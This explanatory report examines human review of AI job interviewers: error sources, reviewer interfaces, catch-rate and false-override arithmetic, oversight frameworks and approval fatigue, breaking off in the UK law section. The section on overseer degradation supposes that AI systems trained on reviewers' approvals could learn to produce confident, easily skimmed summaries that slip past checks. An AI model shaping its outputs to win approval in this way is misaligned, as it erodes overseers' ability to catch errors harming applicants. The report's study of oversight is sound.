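# Human oversight of AI agents that conduct job interviews and other high-stakes conversations

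## How AI interviewers work and where people review them

An AI interviewer is a system that asks questions, listens to the answers and chooses follow-ups in a live conversation whose result affects the person being interviewed. Employers use such systems mostly for first-round job interviews, by phone, video or text chat. Similar systems take medical histories and tutor students. These uses usually come with a promise that a person will look at the result. This person, the reviewer, checks what the AI did or recommended and has the power to change the outcome.

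AI interviewers can now hold a live conversation with applicants. In an older kind of automated interview, applicants record answers to fixed questions and nothing responds to them. In the simulated job interviews of *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), the AI interviewer replied in real time, took turns and clarified its questions. A system that picks its own questions can make mistakes in what it asks as well as in how it judges the answers, and a reviewer who comes in after the call has to deal with both.

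### One applicant, step by step

Anna is a voice agent that the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions uses to interview applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with about 70,000 of these applicants and describe the system in detail in *Voice AI in Firms*.

Before anyone talks to an applicant, software computes an "engagement score". The score rises if her phone number and email address work, if the firm's messages reach her, and if she opens them and answers yes. Applicants below a low threshold hear nothing more. This step could eliminate a capable person who overlooks a text message, and people who review interviews would not notice because she never had one.

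If she clears the threshold, she gets a text message and an email from a named recruiter, with a button marked "Get Interview Call". The firm sent the same wording whether a person or the AI was going to call, so the invitation did not mention AI. That omission is a kind of error, because some applicants quit when they find out, and those who quit before the interview leave no conversation for anyone to check. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,950 active job seekers for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) and reported that 38% had walked away from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Black Enterprise's *24% Of AI-Generated Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours* (2026) reported that 70% of US candidates had no clear notice beforehand that AI would evaluate them.

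When our applicant takes the call, the voice introduces itself as the firm's "AI recruiter" and tells her that a human recruiter will review the recording and make the final decision. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI. A reviewer can use the recording to confirm that the system played the disclosure, but not that the promised review took place, and the applicant has no way of finding out whether it did.

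Three programs now run in a loop. Speech recognition turns the applicant's voice into text, and an accent or a noisy line can cause errors at this step. For example, she says that she handled fifteen calls an hour and the software writes fifty. A reviewer who plays the audio can hear the mistake, but one who only reads the transcript probably won't notice it, because the wrong number appears as the applicant's own words. One applicant told the firm that the AI sometimes did not fully understand their replies.

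The text then goes to a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word. The vendor had trained this model further on thousands of its own interviews. At each turn, the system gives the model the job description, and the model selects the next question. Separate filters block content that is off topic or breaks the rules. The interview guide has up to 14 topics, including location, career goals, work history and pay. Some topics apply only to certain applicants, such as former employees.

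The model can skip a topic. A reviewer can spot this fairly easily by comparing the transcript with the interview guide, if she knows which topics applied. Human recruiters skip topics too. Jabarian and Henkel counted ten or more topics in half of the AI-led interviews and in a quarter of the human-led ones. A missed follow-up is harder to spot than a skipped topic. If the applicant mentions a year out of work and the model moves on to salary, the transcript still reads smoothly. A reviewer who notices the omission has to call the applicant or decide without the answer.

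Anyone who reviews the interviews can easily see cruder failures. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI-led with human-led chat interviews conducted for research, not hiring. On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages unrelated to the conversation. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI-led interviews and revised the system.

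The third program turns the chosen question into synthetic speech. Jabarian and Henkel put the average delay at 0.4 to 1.8 seconds and describe this as indistinguishable from human turn-taking, but they also write that a delay above one second breaks the flow of a conversation. Timing errors can hurt an applicant indirectly. One applicant complained that the line kept cutting out and that the interviewer was already asking the next question before they had answered. Such an interruption is obvious on the recording, but in the transcript it looks like a half-finished answer, and the lowest grade on the firm's scoring grid is for applicants whose answers are incoherent or disorganised.

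The agent crashed, stalled or failed to respond in 7% of AI-led interviews. The share with any technical problem is at least that high, because the 7% excludes misrecognised words and interruptions after which the conversation continued.

How a person reviews the interview after the call depends on the reviewer interface, meaning the screen, recording, transcript, summary or score they work from. PSG's recruiters had the recording, the transcript and the applicant's results on a separate test of language and analytical skills. Other products process the interview further before the reviewer sees it. Amazon Connect Talent analyses the answers and presents recruiters with dashboards, according to TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail*. HireVue's voice interviewer gives recruiters a ranked set of candidates, according to Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview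 Experience*.

A summary can contain an invented detail, such as a supervisory job the applicant never held. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the summary with the recording, but the summary is meant to save her that time. Omissions are worse because nothing in the summary prompts her to check the recording. In *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026), SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, raised a related worry that hiring managers may treat an AI-written narrative as the hiring decision.

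A biased score is the hardest error for an individual reviewer to see. Suppose the scoring model takes a few points off everyone with a certain accent. Each result looks like an ordinary, slightly low score, and listening to the recording may not reveal the bias, since two fair-minded recruiters could easily differ by that much. The pattern appears only when somebody compares groups over hundreds of cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore treat monitoring group fairness as a task that involves examining many decisions together.

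A PSG recruiter then reviews the interview, considering the applicant's customer service experience, English, salary expectations and risk of leaving soon. The recruiter grades the interview from one to three, writes a short justification, and uses the interview and the test together to decide whether the applicant meets the standard. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, presumably because a recruiter who held the interview has already heard it. Recruiters can also be wrong, and the written justification lets a second person check their reasoning.

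Finally, the applicant gets an offer, or the firm keeps her details on file. If the recruiter wrongly made an offer, the firm may find out when the new employee fails to appear for training or leaves within a month. The firm gets no such signal when it wrongly rejects someone. The applicant may not know that the firm has decided. Fortune (2026) reported that about 51% of candidates who completed an AI interview either never heard back or were still waiting, but noted that the survey offered no comparison with human interviewers.

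### Conducting the interview and evaluating it

The process has two jobs, interviewing and evaluating, and a person may control only one of them. At PSG, the AI conducts the interview and a recruiter evaluates it. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, call AI agents of this type "information-collection technologies". If software also ranks the candidates, it does much of the evaluation, even if a recruiter still signs off on the result. A person can also ask the questions while software scores the answers.

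Zhao and Wei (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, their review of 40 works on recruitment AI. They record what a system may do in the workflow (observe, recommend, prepare or execute) separately from its authority over the employment decision. For example, an AI interviewer can phone thousands of people unaided but have no authority to reject any of them.

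A firm can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision even when no human had any say over the evidence. How bad this is depends on the alternative. Human recruiters also conduct patchy interviews, and the topic counts at PSG favour the AI. But a recruiter who is in the conversation can ask again when an answer makes no sense, while one reviewing a recording can't unless the firm lets her call the applicant back.

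Two common phrases describe how closely a person is involved. With a human in the loop, a person approves each case, so the process has an approval point, where it stops until someone agrees. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and steps in only when needed. A deployment can have a human in the loop for one task but not for another. PSG had one for the hiring decision, but the recruiter reviewed the AI-led conversation only after it had ended.

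Some firms use an escalation rule, which passes a live conversation to a person under a stated condition. Workable (2026), a recruiting software company, gave every candidate who dealt with its AI agent the option of talking to a human instead, and 222 of them, about 0.1%, asked to. The company's chief revenue officer warned against reading this as a preference for machines, since candidates had previously filled out a form, waited and usually heard nothing. The figure is also weak evidence that the conversations went well, because an applicant who doesn't know that the agent misheard "fifteen" as "fifty" has no reason to ask for help.

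### Catch rates and false overrides

Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers miss inaccurate AI outputs and that oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct. A *false override* is a reviewer's reversal of a correct AI output.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. A reviewer who has the recording but accepts a false summary without playing it may be showing automation bias. If she is given only the summary, she is not, because she has nothing to check it against. Reviewers in both situations have a low catch rate, but more training would do little for those who have only the summary.

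An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how the two rates interact. An AI assesses 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the assessments are wrong. Reviewers look at all of them. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the share of right assessments that they reverse, then

errors after review = 80 × (1 − *c*) + 920 × *f*

If reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly reverse 5% of the 920 correct assessments, they leave 40 errors in place and add 46. The total is 86, compared with 80 if no one had reviewed the assessments. If reviewers wrongly reverse 2% instead, they add about 18 errors and the total drops to about 58.

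Review reduces the number of errors only if 80 × *c* is greater than 920 × *f*, which means a reviewer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong assessment as a right one. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate. With 20 errors in 1,000 assessments, it is 49. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors would then add more errors than she removes if she reversed more than about 1% of the right assessments.

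This arithmetic counts every error equally, but an employer or an applicant may well not, since a wrongly rejected applicant might lose the job, while wrongly advancing her might only mean one more interview for the firm. Human review that increases the total number of errors could still be worthwhile if it replaces serious errors with mild ones.

It also assumes that reviewers see everyone. Suppose instead that they see only a shortlist of 200 people, and that 50 of the 80 errors are wrongful rejections. Reviewers can then correct at most the other 30 errors, which are people shortlisted by mistake. If they still catch half of the errors they see and wrongly reverse 5% of the correct assessments, they remove 15 of those 30 people and reject eight or nine of the 170 who belonged on the shortlist. That leaves about 74 errors, compared with 86 under full review, because reviewers see fewer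 correct assessments that they could reverse. But wrongful rejections rise from 50 to 58 or 59, whereas full review at the same rates would reduce them to about 34. An employer who tracked only total errors would choose the arrangement that is worse for qualified applicants.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) observe in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that automated screening often rejects written applications before any human reads them. Workable's agent evaluated 1.2 million applications and selected about 350,000 candidates for further contact. If recruiters look only at the people such an agent selects, they will miss any good applicants it rejected, even if they review every later interview perfectly.

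A real employer would not know which 80 assessments were wrong. Experimenters get around this with planted errors, which are mistakes or biases they put into the AI's output so that they know what reviewers should catch.

### How widely employers use AI interviewers

*Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reports a 2025 finding by the testing company TestGorilla that 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least initial interviews. A Greenhouse survey published in November 2026 gives a figure of 41% of employers, but press accounts differ on whom it describes. TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* presents it among results from 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes it to all 1,347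 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. It is safer to apply the 41% only to the UK and Ireland. Either way, the two figures don't show a trend, because the two companies surveyed different groups of employers.

Job seekers report more contact with AI interviewers than the employer figures might suggest. By spring 2026, 63% of US job seekers had been through an AI interview, up 13 percentage points in six months, according to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring*. In Greenhouse's October survey, 42% of British and Irish respondents had done one in the past year, according to *Lidé přepisují životopisy, aby nevypadaly jako od AI*, on the Czech news site Volný. The job seeker figures are higher because a job seeker applies to many employers and needs to meet only one AI interviewer to be counted.

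Employers have adopted AI interviewers most in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, where applicants are numerous, though SHRM reports that employers are also starting to use them for professional jobs. An analyst at the research firm Kyle & Co told SHRM that 95% of buyers are purchasing an AI interviewer for the first time. More than 500 companies use the interview service Ribbon, according to Black Enterprise, and Workable reports over 1,700 customers for the agent it launched in May 2026.

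TestGorilla, Greenhouse, Ribbon and Workable sell hiring products, so they have an interest in showing that AI interviewing is normal. Their figures also count employers, customers or job seekers rather than interviews. In an employer survey, a company that tried an AI interviewer for one warehouse hiring campaign counts as much as PSG, which assigned 40,103 applications to its AI interviewer in three months of 2025.

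## Proposed designs for approval, escalation and review

An employer who promises human review has to decide when the reviewer steps in and what she can do. The reviewer might approve the questions before the system calls anyone, take over a live conversation, check a finished interview, or look for patterns across hundreds of interviews. Researchers and software companies have proposed designs for each of these. Much of the research is about AI oversight in general and uses hiring as one example, so an employer has to adapt it to live interviews.

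### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system must meet four conditions to reduce risk.

An overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to change the system or its effects. A recruiter who can reverse a rejection has it. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that appear to work but have no effect, such as a broken stop button. In hiring, a comment box that nobody reads would be a pseudo-option.

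The human overseer also needs *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Her knowledge can have gaps, as long as she can still do the job. A reviewer who works only from a summary lacks this access if the summary leaves out something important.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can settle on an action and carry it out. She can lose it through exhaustion, or because the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Oversight may therefore fail even with a conscientious recruiter if her employer gives her two hundred similar transcripts to review in a day.

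The last condition is *fitting intentions*, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. As an example of how this can fail, Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair result only by inviting more people who look weaker on paper.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. A reviewer who is shown only a summary is therefore not responsible for overlooking an error that was missing from the summary, even if her firm blames her for it.

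The conditions are harder to use as a checklist because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much of it a given job requires. An employer can't tell from the definitions whether five minutes per interview gives a recruiter "sufficient" knowledge. Someone would have to measure how many errors recruiters catch in that time.

### Before the interview

Bad questions are easiest to correct before any applicant hears them. Amazon Connect Talent, the interviewing product sold by Amazon's cloud computing company AWS, includes an approval step at this stage. Amazon says that AI agents turn a job description into an interview plan with competencies, questions and scoring criteria, and that recruiters approve the plan before the system contacts any candidates. The system then sends the invitations automatically. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs*,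 managers can change the competencies and questions before launch.

One approval covers every interview in the campaign, so a recruiter who removes a bad criterion protects all the applicants. If she overlooks it, reviewers may not notice it later, because the AI will apply it consistently and each score will match the plan. For example, a plan for a warehouse job might give points for "uninterrupted work experience". A parent who took two years off would get a low score, and a reviewer who compared the score with the plan would find nothing wrong.

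Approving the plan covers only part of the conversation. Connect Talent generates questions based on the candidate's answers, so nobody has approved these follow-ups before the candidate hears them. A recruiter could test the interview before launch and give some awkward answers, but she would see only a few of the paths the conversation can take.

TechTarget proposes that employers start recording human decisions even earlier, when they buy and configure the tool. The record should show whether the employer uses a score as one input, as a ranking or as a cutoff. This matters because whoever chooses a cutoff makes part of the hiring decision for every candidate who scores below it.

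Zhao and Wei use a ladder of permissions to describe how far a system may go before a person has to agree:

| Level | What the system may do | An example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| P0, observe | Read information | Read the applications |
| P1, recommend | Suggest a step | Suggest whom to interview |
| P2, prepare | Set up an outside action and wait for approval | Draft an invitation |
| P3, execute | Carry out the action | Send the invitation or hold the interview |

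The approval point lies between P2 and P3. In Zhao and Wei's fictional search for a senior engineer, the system drafts a message to a candidate but cannot send it until an authorised reviewer has seen the candidate pool, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. They require this to prevent "decorative approval", where a person clicks a button without any basis for refusing.

Connect Talent crosses from P2 to P3 once per campaign, when the recruiter approves the plan. Approving each invitation separately would give her more control but would probably bore her quickly. The ladder is less informative about the conversation itself, because any AI interviewer that talks to applicants operates at P3, whether it reads out ten fixed questions or can end the call after a disqualifying answer. An employer would need further rules for what the interviewer may do during the call.

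None of the works that Zhao and Wei coded shows that a system can safely make the final hiring decision alone. Zhao and Wei describe their architecture as a design synthesis and the engineer search as an illustration, and neither has been tested in a trial.

### During the interview

A person can join a live interview when a monitor decides to step in, when the system triggers an escalation rule, or when the applicant asks. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of transfer *handover*. They rank it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, below detecting errors and below *synergy*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

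A recruiter who takes over an interview partway through needs to know what the system has asked, what the applicant answered and why the call was transferred. If the recruiter starts again, the applicant loses time because of the system's failure. An automatic summary could save that time, but it may repeat the error that led to the transfer, such as a misheard answer.

Having a monitor listen to every call in full takes about as much staff time as having a human conduct the interviews. An employer that wants to save labour will therefore ask one person to watch many calls and respond to alerts, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with only a few seconds to react may not have time to find out what is wrong. Software can easily flag a dropped line or a long silence, but a fluent, irrelevant follow-up question triggers no such alert, so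 the monitor would notice it only if they were listening at that moment.

Live takeover would also require someone on shift at all hours, because Connect Talent offers interviews around the clock. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon unveils AI tools to automate hiring and supply chain decisions*, it conducts the interviews and prepares notes for recruiters without human intervention. AWS's FAQs describe review after the interview but don't mention live takeover. A cheaper design would pause the interview and book a call with a recruiter for the next day, which is slower but gives the recruiter time to listen to the recording first.

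An applicant can also ask for a person, as Workable's candidates could. Greenhouse offers a similar option for written applications. If the employer turns it on, applicants get a link to request manual evaluation instead of AI-assisted review. The link helps applicants who object to AI in principle, but it is less useful to those whose objection depends on how the AI treats them, because they have to choose before they see any result.

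Being able to opt out is also of little use to applicants if doing so puts them at the back of the queue. An employer could check this by comparing wait times and advancement rates for applicants who opt out and those who don't, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

### After the interview

Most of the products and proposals place the main human check after the call. Recruiters using Connect Talent, in preview since 28 April 2026, review scores, transcripts and detailed evaluations, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). The product's FAQs also list interview recordings and the reasoning behind the scores. TechTarget shows a recruiter's view with the interview results together in a chat interface.

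This is more than many reviewers would need to catch the errors described earlier. A recruiter who doubts a score can read the AI's reasoning, find the answer in the transcript and play the recording, though she may not do so. AWS's interviews typically last 10 to 20 minutes, and the company sells the product partly on faster decisions. A recruiter who plays every interview in full will save little time compared with holding the interviews herself. In its FAQs, AWS promises a complete audit trail but gives no figures on how often recruiters open a recording or change a score, and it mentions no warning for transcription that may be wrong.

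TechRepublic's *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Into AI Tools for Hiring* reports that the dashboard leaves out candidates' names and identifying information, which an AWS executive said would focus recruiters on skills rather than demographics. But the recording reveals a candidate's accent and usually gives some idea of their age and sex. A recruiter who reads only the transcript preserves the anonymity but can't hear that the software turned "fifteen" into "fifty". An employer has to choose between keeping the candidate anonymous and checking the transcript against the recording, at least for interviews where the transcript looks doubtful.

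The order in which a reviewer sees information can also change her judgment. HireVue's *Evaluation Features* describes an evaluator screen for recorded interviews, with a video player beside a list of candidates that the reviewer can sort by HireVue score. If she sorts the list and starts at the top, she knows whether each candidate scored high or low before hearing them speak. Sterz and colleagues warn that seeing a score first can anchor people, making them notice evidence that fits it.

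*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that reviewers make up their own minds before they see the AI's output. The paper calls this *pre-commitment* and notes that it also leaves an audit trail. In an interview system, the recruiter would listen to the interview and enter a grade before seeing the AI's score. If her grade differed from the AI's score, she could go back to the recording. However, she would have to assess the applicant from scratch, which is the work the employer wanted to avoid. An employer might therefore use pre-commitment only for a random sample of interviews and for applicants near the cutoff.

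Reviewers who disagree with a score need a way to change it. In *Overriding an AI-generated score*, a help page for the hiring software company Maki, Penda explains that all users except those with the "Interviewer" role can override scores. Penda gives "no fixed rule" for when to do so and leaves the decision to the recruiter, but mentions technical problems and scores that the recruiter feels don't fairly reflect the candidate's performance.

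Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring a written report for every override could discourage correct overrides. A reviewer would have to write a paragraph to disagree with the AI but could agree with one click. An employer could instead ask for the same short justification for either decision.

Zhao and Wei propose changing the assessment so that the system marks each hiring criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown, and cites evidence for its answer. This suits AI interviews well because an interviewer that skips a topic leaves a gap in the evidence. If the system never asked about shift work, the reviewer would see "unknown" and could call the applicant, whereas a single overall score might count the missing answer against her without the reviewer knowing.

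### Deciding which interviews to check

*Effective human oversight of AI-based systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats finding bad AI outputs as a signal detection task, and Gaube and colleagues build on this account. Signal detection theory comes from research on perception and describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer gathers cues, such as a garbled sentence or a low score for someone who sounds capable, and steps in when the evidence passes her threshold. How well she does depends on how clearly the cues separate wrong scores from right ones and on where she sets that threshold.

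The standard version of the theory measures the clarity of the cues as

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct assessments. Her *d′* is about 1.64. If she becomes more cautious and reverses only 2% of the correct assessments, with cues no clearer than before, her catch rate falls to about 34%. With 80 errors in 1,000 assessments, about 71 errors would remain after her review, compared with 86 before she changed her threshold. She catches fewer errors and still does better overall.

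Giving the reviewer clearer cues helps more. If access to recordings raised her *d′* to 2.5 and she still reversed 2% of the correct assessments, she would catch about 67% of the errors and about 45 would remain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why telling reviewers to "be more critical" can backfire. The instruction may only lower their threshold, so they catch more errors but also reverse more correct assessments.

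Gaube and colleagues break the detection task into steps that an employer can check separately. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To catch the misheard "fifteen", the reviewer needs the recording, has to play the right part, and must know that fifteen calls an hour is plausible for the job.

Software could also select which cases the reviewer sees. Sterz and colleagues describe a tool that identifies applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the rest. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts her to individual outputs that may be unfair. In the simplest case, she responds to an alert by checking whether the score is plausible. With experience, she might also learn when the system is likely to treat someone unfairly.

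These filters reduce the number of cases reviewers must check, but they add another source of error. If a filter wrongly clears a biased score, no reviewer will see it. An employer could also send reviewers a random sample of the cleared cases to estimate how often the filter is wrong.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked people who do this kind of checking what would help them. They held workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science, using an AI system that had graded written student tests rather than interviews. Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to find grading errors in two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. In the second, they built paper mock-ups of a better interface.

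Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more focused approaches. Some used what they had learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly, some concentrated on borderline cases, and others focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This last approach may keep a reviewer motivated, but it could be a poor way to find errors if the AI has more trouble with difficult answers.

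The twelve workshop participants wanted to understand their role, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully, and talk with other reviewers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues drew twelve design considerations from these wishes and a model of good work from organisational psychology. The workshops are useful evidence of what frustrates reviewers, but they were small and used paper prototypes, so they don't show whether the resulting screens would help reviewers catch more errors.

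Time would be a bigger problem with interviews. Playing eighty-two 15-minute interviews would take more than 20 hours, so a reviewer who wants to check everything has to rely on transcripts or summaries. A more practical screen might let her click on the reason for a score and hear the 30 seconds of audio it is based on.

### Across many interviews

Gaube and colleagues' oversight framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. The framework has three layers of overseers. *Real-time* overseers deal with individual outputs, *systemic* overseers look at results in bulk to monitor how the system behaves over time, and *compliance* overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. They include the systemic layer because checking individual interviews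 is a poor way to find small biases. People in every layer repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary.

In the framework's hiring example, applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the rating to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. The example doesn't include a live conversation with an AI interviewer, so it doesn't cover mistakes the AI could make in one.

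Gaube and colleagues are mainly concerned with transcription errors that lower an applicant's rating. For example, an applicant might speak English as a second language and have a poor microphone. The transcription software gets many of her words wrong, and a second program rates her poorly based on the faulty text.

The hiring manager works in the real-time layer. She has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the *word error rate*, roughly the share of words the software transcribed incorrectly. She also listens for accents and dialects that the software might transcribe poorly. If she thinks the rating is unreliable for this applicant, she can ignore it and assess the recording herself. She then reports the problem to the other layers.

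The warning tool is harder to build than the example suggests. Calculating a word error rate requires a correct transcript for comparison, which nobody has for a new applicant. A real tool would have to estimate the rate, perhaps from the speech recogniser's confidence scores. Such an estimate could miss cases where the recogniser gave a wrong word a high score.

A technician monitors the whole system. Her dashboard shows fairness metrics and alerts her when a benchmark is outside its limits. She looks for changes such as falling ratings for one group of applicants. If she finds a problem, she can warn the others or stop the evaluation software.

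Compliance officers then judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. A lower average for one group isn't enough to show unfairness, because the groups may differ in relevant experience. The officers can also stop the software and suggest how to fix it.

All the overseers in the published example decide when to intervene according to their training, duties and judgment. The example contains no numerical thresholds, such as a word error rate at which the manager must discard a rating or a gap between groups at which the technician must stop the system. Yet Gaube and colleagues write that documenting roles and decision thresholds in the hiring case exposed a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers. The manager might assume that the technician will deal with a bad microphone because the problem is technical, while the technician waits for the manager to report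 it.

A template can reasonably leave the numbers out because it has to work for many employers, and a threshold that suits 5,000 applicants could be useless for 50. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the software takes three points off everyone with a certain accent. With a conventional statistical test, a technician would need about 400 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 40 in each group, her chance would be about 15%. If she stopped the system whenever a small group had a low average, she would often stop it unnecessarily.

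But an individual employer knows roughly how many people apply and could set its own thresholds before the first interview. Without them, the people who decide whether a problem is serious enough to stop also have to deal with the consequences of stopping. In the example, the hiring manager answers to a group leader for finishing the task quickly. Gaube and colleagues list large numbers of applicants and limited time as reasons problems may go undetected.

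The example also has no step for earlier applicants. If the technician stops the software in June, people it underrated in May might already have received rejections. A compliance officer could suggest reopening their cases, but nobody is required to do so. An employer could easily add that requirement if it kept the recordings.

### The objection that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that designs like these will work if AI agents continue to develop as they have, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They first say that an agent produces plans and intermediate steps faster than a person can read them and keeps asking her to approve the next action. After many harmless requests, she stops paying close attention, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

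The recruiter's skills may also decline. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared when the machines fail. A recruiter who spends a year reading AI-written briefs may get worse at noticing what a good interviewer would have asked.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train systems on human feedback. If they count a tired reviewer's approval as success, they may train the system to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. In hiring, this could happen if a vendor trained its system on whether recruiters accepted the summaries.

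Their argument applies only partly to interviews, because they mainly discuss agents whose users approve actions while the agent works, with many examples from programming. A recruiter who reviews finished interviews doesn't face constant permission requests and can pause the recording to think. But she has a long queue of similar cases, so she could still plausibly get bored and lose practice. Some of the evidence for lost skill is preliminary, such as developers' reports about their own attention and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which is closer to professional review but still very different from interviewing.

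Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They draw this distinction in response to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. An AI interviewer falls somewhere between a search engine and this kind of agent, since the recruiter judges a finished record but can't change the conversation that produced it.

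Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but unlike some others, they doubt that these would be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read an explanation and a wrong one can mislead her. They therefore want employers to redesign the reviewer's job as well as the screen she uses, and suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. For example, recruiters could hold some interviews themselves each month, which would also give the employer human-led interviews to compare with the AI's.

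Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If recruiters spend less and less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped checking. An employer can test this more directly by planting errors for reviewers to catch. A false low score planted in a real applicant's file could lose her the job if the reviewer misses it, so the employer would have to use fictional applicants or correct the file before anyone acted on it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know what is being measured may also learn to game it, perhaps by leaving each recording open for a few minutes before clicking "approve".

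Finally, they recommend that a person who oversees an AI should not benefit from approving its output. Gaube and colleagues' hiring manager would not meet this condition, because she oversees the ratings and also has to fill the job quickly. A separate reviewer would have fewer reasons to approve a rating without checking it properly, but she would probably know less about the job. A large employer could have the hiring manager review every case and an independent reviewer check a sample, but smaller firms may have nobody else who can do the review.

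The remedies are plausible, but breaks, practice interviews and second reviewers all take staff time, which reduces the savings that led employers to buy an AI interviewer. An employer might reasonably pay for them where a wrongful rejection does serious harm, and it should include them when estimating the cost of the AI interviewer.

### Which proposals have been tested

Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues, and Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and did not run experiments with people reviewing AI interviews. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Teams of co-authors filled it in for each field, which showed that people can use it to document oversight and spot unclear roles, but not that overseers who follow the resulting plan catch more errors.

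Some of the components have been studied in other tasks. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which training that exposed people to a system's errors helped them recognise such errors later. They also report that making people think about a case before deciding seems to partly reduce anchoring, although people like the system less. They caution that the benefits of training and of showing confidence scores have been inconsistent across studies.

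In another tested method, called *conformal prediction*, the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. People who chose from such a set were more accurate on certain tasks.

This would make a simple escalation rule for interviews. The software would record an applicant's grade if it could narrow it to a "two", and a recruiter would decide if it could not separate a "two" from a "three". But the guarantee depends on having correct answers to learn from. In hiring, the software would probably learn from recruiters' past grades, so the 95% would refer to agreement with those recruiters, including any biases they had. The guarantee also assumes that new applicants resemble earlier ones, and it holds only on average, so the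 software could meet the 95% target overall while doing much worse for a small group with an unfamiliar accent.

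## What laws and regulators require of a human reviewer

An employer can pick from these designs, but in some places the law sets a minimum. Laws differ on when a person has to review a decision and on what that person must know, see and be able to change. An invented case makes these laws easier to compare.

An AI interviewer holds 15-minute interviews with 500 applicants, then scores and ranks them. A recruiter reads AI-written summaries of the top 40 and decides whom to invite to a second interview, without opening any recordings. The software sends the other 460 applicants rejections that nobody has checked. Playing all the recordings would take the recruiter 125 hours, and the top 40 would take 10.

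### When a person has to review a decision

The UK's current rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under Article 22A of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An employer may reject applicants this way, but it must tell them about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. These duties do not apply if a person meaningfully reviews every decision before it takes effect.

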